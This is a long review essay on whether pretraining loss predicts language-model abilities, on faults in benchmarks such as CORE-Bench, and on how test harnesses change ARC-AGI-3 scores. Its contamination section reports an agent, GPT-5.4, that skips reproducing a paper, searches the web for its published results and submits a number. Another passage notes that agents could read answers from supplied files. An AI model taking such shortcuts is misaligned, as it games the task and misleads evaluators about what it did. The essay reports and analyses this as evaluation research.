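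This also complicates the finding of Du and colleagues. The probability they used as a smooth measure also depends on the wrong options, so it may have stayed flat while the models were already getting better at producing the right answer. Their thresholds are real features of the scores, but they don't prove that nothing relevant was improving before the models reached them.

### Eighteen tasks out of 46

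How common are the awkward cases? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the full set of 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and looked at each separately. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and followed a simple function of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves
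- nonmonotonic: scores change direction along the way
- noisy: there is a trend, but the results scatter widely around it
- trendless: scores show no clear relation to loss
- breakthrough: scores stay flat and then climb steeply

The 39% figure depends partly on what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues treat a breakthrough as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, whereas Bhagia and colleagues had some success fitting this kind of S-shaped curve. Testing more models near the steep part might make a few of these tasks predictable, but it would not help with tasks on which models do worse as they get better at predicting text. The high failure rate is also compatible with the accurate forecast by Gadre and colleagues, who averaged over a favourable selection of tasks.

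The choice of text for measuring loss can change the result too. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When HellaSwag scores are plotted against loss on held-out text from C4, both groups lie on the same curve. But when the loss is measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appear to score much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because the C4 models are bad at predicting code, which has little to do with HellaSwag's task of choosing how a scene continues. On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, RedPajama looks better than C4 when loss is measured on C4 and worse when it is measured on code, so someone using these curves to choose training data could pick either one depending on the text used to measure loss.

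Lourie and colleagues also compared the results with those of another project, which had trained models on some of the same collections and shared ten of the tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one project and improved steadily in the other. The projects differed in model design, prompts and the number of options per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's scores showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues excluded another shared task, Social IQa, from their analysis because one version of the testing software had contained the wrong answer key.

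### A stable link when the training data stay the same

Much of the disorder goes away when models learn from the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with over 6,000 snapshots of models. They varied one feature at a time and checked whether the curve from one loss to another moved. The curve had the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

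where L_train is the loss on general text, L_test is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, E_train and E_test are the lowest losses that such a model could reach on each, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the size of the model, the length of text it could take in at once, or the settings of the training algorithm hardly moved the curve. Changing the tokenizer or the design of the network moved it a little. Changing the training text moved it a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from a collection had a visible effect.

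Four of their models, for example, had about 420 million parameters each and nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that none of them had trained on. Two used the Llama design, which is a transformer, like most current language models. The other two used Mamba, which reads text by updating a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier token.

| Design | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag answers | PIQA answers | MMLU answers |
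|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |

Models trained on the same text have similar losses on HellaSwag and PIQA answers despite their different designs. The models trained on C4 do better on those two benchmarks than the models trained on the Pile, but worse on MMLU. So we can learn rather little about two models with different training data from their equal loss on one text. Models that share training text don't match exactly, though, as the two C4 models differ by 0.29 on MMLU.

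These are losses on answers rather than scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the curve fitted a Mamba model well on ARC-Challenge even though the model never beat chance there. Their result shows that models with the same data and loss predict the right answers about equally well, but it doesn't show whether they pick the right answers equally often.

Qin and colleagues also measured accuracy, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters. Some were trained repeatedly on a limited collection of documents, and others on the same documents plus paraphrases written by another model. When the team plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on one curve. On harder tasks such as GSM8K, where models of this size get almost nothing right, they plotted the loss on correct answers and again found a single curve. This extends the rule a little,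 since paraphrases are in some sense new text, but all the text still derived from the same collection.

Lourie, the 46-task study's first author, reached a similar view the following year in work with colleagues on tuning small models. They describe a "perplexity–capability correspondence", in which models with equal loss have equal capabilities if the training data is fixed, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. They compared transformers that rescale their internal signals before each processing step with others that do so afterwards, and both kinds followed the same trend on several easy benchmarks. They also say that changing the data breaks the correspondence. The two studies are compatible because equal loss can mean equal ability even if ability doesn't follow a simple curve as loss falls. For example, Du and colleagues found equal scores at equal loss on MMLU,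 although the curve had a kink in it.

### Equal loss, unequal results

Even when two models are trained on the same data, the one with the lower loss may not be the better one after further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step. They then fine-tuned each model on examples from a task and tested the result.

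One group of models had a billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter. Their pretraining loss on held-out text was 2.6088 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning problems, the second and third models did noticeably better than the first, which a developer who went by loss would have kept. In four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest loss.

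Han and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay makes a model easier to adapt. Simple classifiers identified a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from these models' internal states, and the models had overfitted their training text less. Both are plausible reasons, but the experiments don't show which matters. Each group contained at most ten models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a few pairs in which the model with the lower loss performed worse are enough to show that choosing the lowest loss can be a mistake.

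This doesn't directly contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who tested models without fine-tuning them and tried only two values of weight decay, 0.1 and 0.033, both at the low end of the range Han and colleagues explored. Loss may predict what a model can do straight after pretraining but not how well it does after fine-tuning.

Differences in training data are the more common reason that loss fails to predict abilities. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. With the same computing power, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They then measured the loss of over 50 open models from several developers on one set of texts, and found models with the same loss but clearly different scores on MMLU and BBH. Only the first comparison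 isolates the effect of data, because models from different developers also differ in many other ways.

### Choosing which tokens to count

An average over all tokens includes many that are irrelevant to the ability being predicted, so several teams have tried to count only the relevant ones. The simplest way is to use the loss on correct answers, as Bhagia and colleagues did. This loss changes gradually even while the model still gets every answer wrong, which makes it useful for small models. But for the model with 7 billion parameters, a forecast of the ARC-Challenge score based on loss on ordinary web text was off by 1.4% of the score, compared with about 17% for one based on loss on the answers.

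Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. This made the forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag worse, although the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues gave reason to expect an improvement. Even though the wrong options matter, it is evidently hard to predict how a model will score them.

Ge and colleagues developed a more flexible method, which gives every token in a set of texts its own weight:

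C = −(1/n) · Σ wᵢ · log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of characters and wᵢ is the weight of token tᵢ. A small language model with an added scoring layer produces the weights. An algorithm then adjusts them to make an S-shaped function of C fit the benchmark scores of a set of known models as closely as possible. In a worked puzzle about people who swap coloured balls, for example, the tokens that required keeping track of the balls got high weights.

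They fitted the weights on smaller open models and tested the forecasts on ten larger ones. On MMLU, the mean squared error fell from 0.024 with ordinary loss to 0.0015 with weighted loss, or from typical errors of about 15 percentage points to about 4. The weights improved forecasts on five of the six benchmarks, all but HellaSwag. Loss on correct answers did worse than ordinary loss on all six. Ge and colleagues think this is because the training data affect how readily a model produces the particular wording of an answer, regardless of whether it can answer the question correctly. That would explain why the same measure worked quite well for Bhagia and colleagues, whose models were all trained on the same data.

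The weighted loss depends partly on benchmarks, because the algorithm set the weights to reproduce benchmark scores. If a benchmark is a poor test of reasoning, the weighted loss will reflect whatever makes models do well on that benchmark. The method can save researchers from running the benchmark, but they can't use it to check whether the scores mean what people think they mean.

### How far post-training breaks the link

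Models built on the same base model share its pretraining loss, but their scores can still be far apart. Scores that Ge and colleagues collected show that the differences between base and chat models vary by benchmark. The open model Yi-1.5-6B got 64.9% on MMLU as a base model and 64.8% as a chat model, but its GSM8K score rose from 61.3% to 75.4%. An older model in the series, Yi-6B, got 44.8% on BBH as a base model and 31.0% as a chat model.

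In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate a ceiling for each amount of pretraining compute, defined as the score that only about 2% of post-trained models exceed. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the ceiling was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

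Base models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. This makes sense if pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and post-training teaches a model to use it in a particular way. Pretraining may therefore still be a fair guide to how the finished model will do on tests of knowledge, but for mathematics it gives at best an idea of what good post-training could achieve. Even that idea goes out of date, because the ceiling in mathematics kept rising for the same amount of compute, while on four of the six benchmarks it barely changed from one period to the next.

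Zhang and colleagues studied compute rather than loss, so their results are only indirect evidence about loss. Some of the rise in mathematics performance may come from better pretraining data, which would also change the loss. Their data also cover only models that developers released, so the true ceiling would be higher if there were a better recipe that nobody has tried.

### What experiments on small open models can show

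The best evidence about causes comes from retraining a model with one feature changed, which takes a lot of computing time. Qin and colleagues used over 250,000 hours on H100 chips to train models of at most 600 million parameters. Han and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters. Du and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion, but used a single mixture of training text. Collections of open models include larger ones, and comparing them can show that models with equal loss sometimes score differently, but seldom why, because the models differ in so many ways.

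A developer who compares two designs on the same data, and will post-train both in the same way, has a decent reason to prefer the one with the lower loss. That reason gets weaker as the planned model gets larger than the test models. When Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of small runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. They also compared two transformer designs, and which one did better at very large sizes depended on whether they assumed that both would eventually reach the same irreducible loss. Thresholds like those that Du and colleagues found are another risk, because test models that have not reached a threshold give little sign of what happens beyond it.

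Large developers can run the same experiments on models closer in size to those whose abilities they want to predict. Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI reported forecasting some of GPT-4's task performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI did not disclose the method and acknowledged that it could not predict certain abilities.

The benchmarks in these experiments are mostly short questions with one right answer, which are also very different from tasks where an agent works for hours with tools. An agent can notice a mistake and go back to fix it, so its chance of finishing a long task is not simply the product of its chances at each step. Success on long tasks therefore may not rise as steeply as the ten-token example suggests once single steps become reliable. None of these experiments measured how loss relates to the ability to notice and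 fix mistakes.

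## Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure

The experiments on loss aimed to predict benchmark scores, but predicting a score accurately is of little use if the score doesn't reflect the ability people take it to measure.

### From an ability to a percentage

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes four parts of a classic machine-learning benchmark: a problem that fixes what the model must predict, a standard dataset split into training and test data, a scoring metric, and a public leaderboard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that suits language models better. A benchmark's makers start with an ability, choose tasks to stand in for it, score the answers, and then make a claim about the ability, and they can go wrong at any of these steps.

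CORE-Bench is a good benchmark to follow through the steps because researchers have documented its faults unusually fully. It is meant to measure computational reproducibility, which means reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. Its test set has 45 tasks, each built on one paper from computer science, medicine or the social sciences. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code, the data and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as the height of a curve at a certain point. A program compares the answers with a key, and the published score is the percentage of tasks solved.

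The benchmark includes only papers whose code was already known to run and give the published results. The score therefore can't show whether an agent would notice that a result does not reproduce, and finding such failures is a large part of why people try to reproduce papers.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found further faults by reading the logs of strong agents. In 20 of the 45 tasks, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper, usually because the answer was in a file supplied with the code. For one question, an agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours.

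The scoring rule had its own problems. Since some code gives slightly different numbers each time, the program accepts any number within a range calculated from several runs:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a constant that depends on n. With three runs, the range extends about five standard deviations either way. If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single point, so an agent that reports 0.8314 fails if the key has 0.83. Nadgir and colleagues found grading errors in seven tasks, some caused by rounding and others by questions with more than one correct answer. Three more tasks had unclear or mistaken questions, and four were impossible, for instance because a dataset was no longer online.

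One task asked for the highest value on an axis, but its answer key gave the lowest. On a test of 45 tasks, that error lowers a flawless agent's score by 2.2 percentage points. It doesn't affect the score of an agent that can't get the code to run, which may be why nobody noticed it earlier. Early agents often got stuck on conflicts between software versions, long before they could find a shortcut or reach a wrong answer key. Errors affected 15 tasks and shortcuts affected 20, with four tasks in both groups, so 31 of the 45 needed repair or removal. There is no reason to expect the shortcuts, which raise scores, to cancel out the errors, which lower them.

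Newer benchmarks need such repairs too. APEX-Agents tests models on work in banking, consulting and corporate law. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new version, released in September 2026, no longer rewards noncommittal answers.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect questions and a perfect key, a score would be uncertain, because the questions are only a sample of those the makers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

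SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a model that scores 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the margin is about 5.5 points either way. With an endless supply of similar questions, its score might well settle at 75% or 85%.

Suppose another model scores 77%. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on their difference is about 8 points, so a 3-point lead doesn't show which model is better. The benchmark would need roughly 1,400 questions for a 3-point lead to exceed the margin.

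Models usually answer the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Suppose two models score 80% and 77% on the same 200 questions. If only one model is right on 20 of the questions, and the leader is right on 13 of those, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, which is larger than the 3-point lead. If only one model is right on just six questions, and it is the leader every time, the evidence is stronger, because a result that one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time between equal models. Readers can't tell from the two scores alone which of these happened.

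Benchmarks for agents are often small, because each task takes a lot of work to build and run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE Agent* page lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 51.11% on CORE-Bench Hard (23 of 45 tasks) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 44.44% (20 of 45). The margin of error on the higher score is nearly 15 points, so the decimal places are meaningless.

The simple formula fails at the extremes, where it gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero. Nadgir and colleagues correct for this with the Wilson interval, which for a perfect score runs from n/(n + 1.96²) to 1. An agent that solves 39 out of 39 tasks could therefore have a true success rate as low as 91%.

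These margins of error don't account for a poor choice of questions. The formulas assume that the questions are a random sample of everything the test is supposed to cover, and few benchmark makers choose them that way.

### Contamination

A model can also score well because it saw the questions, or close copies of them, during training. If it remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and has a success rate of a on the rest, its score is

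c + (1 − c) · a

A model that answers 60% of unfamiliar questions correctly will score 68% on a benchmark if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It will then rank above a better model that scores 65% without having memorised any.

The usual way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a fresh set, and conclude that contamination has probably helped to raise GSM8K scores over time. That seems likely, but the drop doesn't measure how much a model has memorised, because the new questions may also be harder. When researchers collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes the new pictures as a harder sample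 from the same task.

Agents with internet access can look for answers during the test. On one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the link, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right number, the grading program would have counted the task as solved.

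Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and putting a unique string of characters in the published files, so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. These measures don't stop developers from keeping the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so over the years their methods come to suit that benchmark even if no model is trained on its questions.

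### Kinds of validity

Psychologists had to deal with similar problems in tests of personality, and they distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

Face validity means that a test looks like a test of the ability. It is the easiest kind of validity to get and the least convincing. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, looks like a test of scientific reasoning, and people have quoted scores of 87% as "graduate-level reasoning". *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) objects that the figure comes from 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects, which do not test reasoning. That may go too far, since some of the questions are hard to answer without reasoning, but a percentage of right answers doesn't separate reasoning from recall.

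A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score therefore does not show that a model can handle large numbers. CORE-Bench may have had a similar gap because it covered only three fields, so Nadgir and colleagues built another set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. On this set, 12 agents scored between 84% and 100%. These scores may be slightly too high, because the last round of checks, which removed five tasks as faulty, examined only tasks that agents had failed. Still, the narrow choice of fields doesn't seem to have hidden a serious weakness.

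A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with scores on tests of different abilities. Discriminant validity is harder to show for language models. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different domains. It suggests this may be because developers work on every domain at once, or because there is a general factor of ability, as with IQ in people. Either way, a new reasoning test's agreement with older ones is weak evidence that it measures reasoning, because it might agree just as well with a test of chemistry facts.

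A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outcome outside the test, such as success in a job. A test may have this validity for people but not for models. Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes a take-home test for engineers that over 1,000 applicants have completed and that has helped the company hire dozens of them. Given the same time limit, Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants. The company redesigned the test, and did not conclude that the model could replace most of the people who took it. An applicant who writes fast code in a few hours probably has other skills that the job needs, but a model that does the same may lack them.

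### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues examined how much benchmark makers check that their benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and filled in a questionnaire on each.

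About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 12% took their questions only from data that was easy to get. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key. Only 16% of the papers gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models, and just 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

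These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, and its coverage ends before most current tests for agents appeared. But so many papers lack statistics that occasional misreadings could hardly account for it.

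Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K:

- *Define the ability.* The makers of GSM8K describe school arithmetic clearly, but also speak of "informal reasoning", and the problems mix reasoning with reading comprehension.
- *Measure nothing else.* A model can reason correctly and slip on a multiplication, so the scoring program could accept a formula and do the sum itself.
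- *Choose representative tasks.* The problems are varied, but should include reworded versions, because small changes in wording can throw models off.
- *Admit the limits of reused data.* This doesn't apply, since the makers wrote new problems.
- *Prepare for contamination.* They kept no secret questions in reserve.
- *Compare models statistically.* They used a large sample and repeated their runs.
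- *Analyse the errors.* They did not, though later researchers did and used the results to improve models.
- *Justify the test's validity.* They explain how GSM8K differs from older problem sets, but not how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they find it less convincing as evidence of logical reasoning.

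### When the best models all score the same

Even a valid benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score about the same on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this problem, called saturation, in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appeared regularly in developers' reports. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, languages and answer format, and whether its questions were public.

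Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They first estimate the uncertainty of the difference:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

and then calculate

saturation = e^(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 if the five best models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows beyond the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that scored 0.9 or more.

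The formula divides by √n, whereas the usual standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it greatly exaggerates the uncertainty for large tests. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 87.5%. The index is 0.73, so the benchmark counts as saturated, yet by the usual formula the gap is 5.6 standard errors, far too large to be chance. When Akhtar and colleagues tried n instead of √n, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of √n, when n would also have been reasonable.

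The index also measures only how close the top scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as scores clustering near the highest level the benchmark allows, and use "stagnation" for models that are stuck together lower down. But they take the best score so far as the ceiling, so a solved task and one that nobody knows how to improve on can get the same index value.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though a difference that small could be chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index gives the same score gap more weight when the test is larger.

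Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, was still unsaturated when the team collected its data. This evidence is encouraging but not firm, because the groups differed considerably in age. Several other supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones, and multilingual tests looked more durable only because they were newer.

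Keeping the questions private didn't seem to prevent saturation either. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study was unlikely to detect any but a very large effect. Secrecy protects a test against contamination, but if models really become better at the task, their scores will still converge near the top.

Benchmark makers usually respond to saturation by making harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that most reasoning tests can no longer be built the old way, from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours but models can't. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of these conditions, for example by using unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, though such tests cost more to make.

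### What a saturated benchmark can still show

Nadgir and colleagues repaired CORE-Bench Hard instead of replacing it. They also added ten tasks and tested 20 combinations of model, harness and settings on the resulting 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them and several others solved 38. Agents still scored high with the shortcuts removed, so the earlier high scores were mostly deserved.

The agents still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4 at high effort, with 38 tasks each, but cost about 60% less. Five agents averaged a 93% success rate over repeated runs, but when asked afterwards how confident they were, they gave an average of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it would not help someone decide which results to check.

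The logs also showed that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the paper's own code, but 68% of the time when they gave up and rewrote it from scratch. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred.

Finally, the researchers ran a small randomised experiment to test whether an agent saves people time. Five of them made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, half with an agent and half without. Working without one took 2.1 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the 25 unaided attempts ran into the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with an agent did. But the researchers were testing themselves and knew when they had help. The experiment gives CORE-Bench some support from outside the benchmark, but since it used only one agent, it can't show whether agents with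 higher scores save more time.

### Can a flawed test still rank models correctly?

Many of these faults raise or lower scores, but people often only want to know which model is better. Koyejo compares a benchmark used this way to a compass, which has to point in the right direction. Deciding whether a system is good enough to release requires a certificate, so the score itself has to be meaningful, not just the ranking. Models were less accurate on the new ImageNet pictures but stayed in almost the same order, which shows that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores don't carry over to new data.

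Moritz Hardt makes a broader case for model rankings in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally did well on ImageNet too. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy pictures from the web that resembled ImageNet in size but little else. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because developers reused public test sets in ways that statisticians warned against, and the field advanced anyway.

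The ImageNot result is impressive, but it ranks designs all trained on the same data. Language models from different developers are trained on different data, and some have had more preparation for a given test than others. As with loss, comparisons are much safer when the data are the same. Hardt accepts this and suggests giving every model the same practice before the test. Quanta Magazine's introduction to an interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

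Rankings can also fail when a benchmark combines many tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weaker model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but second on the other two, between B and A. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B leads, although neither has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way.

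Saturation is another threat to rankings. Nadgir and colleagues tested the same 12 agents on the repaired CORE-Bench and on the tasks from other fields. The agent using GPT-5.1 came eleventh on the repaired benchmark and tied for third on the new tasks. Five agents that had tied at 97.4% on the repaired benchmark ranged from 84% to 100% on the new ones. There were only 19 new tasks, so that range is a difference of three tasks, and most of the reshuffling may be chance. A ranking of nearly equal agents is useless for that reason, since chance can reorder them on a new test.

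The forum post *General capability* points out that if benchmarks show only which model is better, and not by how much, we can't use them to tell how fast AI is improving or whether progress is speeding up.

Epoch AI defends benchmarks partly for uses other than ranking models. In one of its tests, a model plays a long board game repeatedly, and its later games are compared with its earlier ones to see whether it learns from experience. This makes it less important whether the score is a good measure of strategic skill. Models have so far shown little or no improvement. In another benchmark, models write large programs in both common and rare programming languages. They do nearly as well in the rare ones, which suggests that their skill isn't limited to the languages they were trained on most. Comparisons like these, in which the test stays the same and one condition changes, avoid many of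 the problems with comparing developers' headline scores. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker describes the present as a golden age of benchmarking because there is more to learn from testing capable models, though benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of the questions people have.

Koyejo notes that a developer that trusts a bad compass usually wastes some of its own time and computing power, whereas a bad certificate can harm users who had no part in the test. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) identify saturation on a flawed test as the worst case for regulators, because it can make an open question about a capability look settled. Certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but according to Koyejo, nobody has yet built a general one for open-ended AI systems.

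## How test conditions change scores and comparisons

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, in one harness and 70.3% in another. Even when the tasks are sound, a model's score also depends on how the testers run it.

In ARC-AGI-3 the model sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying actions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played.

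The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from earlier steps of a game. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets too long.

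The choice of harness also changes which model comes first:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness and trails by 2 with the adapter. (Its 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that gives one score per model without naming the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, since the standard one is lower.)

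### Effort, cost and memory

ARC Prize published more detail on GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 version. Users can set how much this model reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize tested the model at all six settings in both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard ($ thousand) | Cost, adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
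| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 points with the adapter. Two testers who each used a different one of these setups would draw opposite conclusions about how much effort matters for these games. It is not clear why the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little.

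The best standard run was also the cheapest, probably because a model wastes fewer moves once it has learned how a game works. So a bigger budget doesn't always mean a better score, and a spending limit can hurt a model that plays poorly more than one that plays well.

The harness can also distort claims about progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July 2026, scored 7.8% in the official harness. Many reports compared this with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% in the official one. An increase from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months is still remarkable, but part of the reported jump came from changing the harness.

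### Why a capability score is a lower bound

No tester can try every way of prompting and equipping a model, so a score can fall short of the model's capability. If S(m, c) is the score of model m under conditions c, then

capability of m = max over all c of S(m, c) ≥ S(m, c₀)

where c₀ stands for the conditions that the tester happened to use.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how far below the maximum a score can be. OpenAI staff wondered why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on retained reasoning and compaction, the same two features the adapter uses. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

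Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised the same model's score much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write down a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, although its weights were unchanged. The model could therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, despite its low first score.

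Anthropic found a smaller gap on a task where a model has to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that does calculations on a chip. Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with the company's standard harness, the software around the model, and 427 times faster with an experimental one. That is a large difference for a developer trying to judge whether a model could do the work of its engineers.

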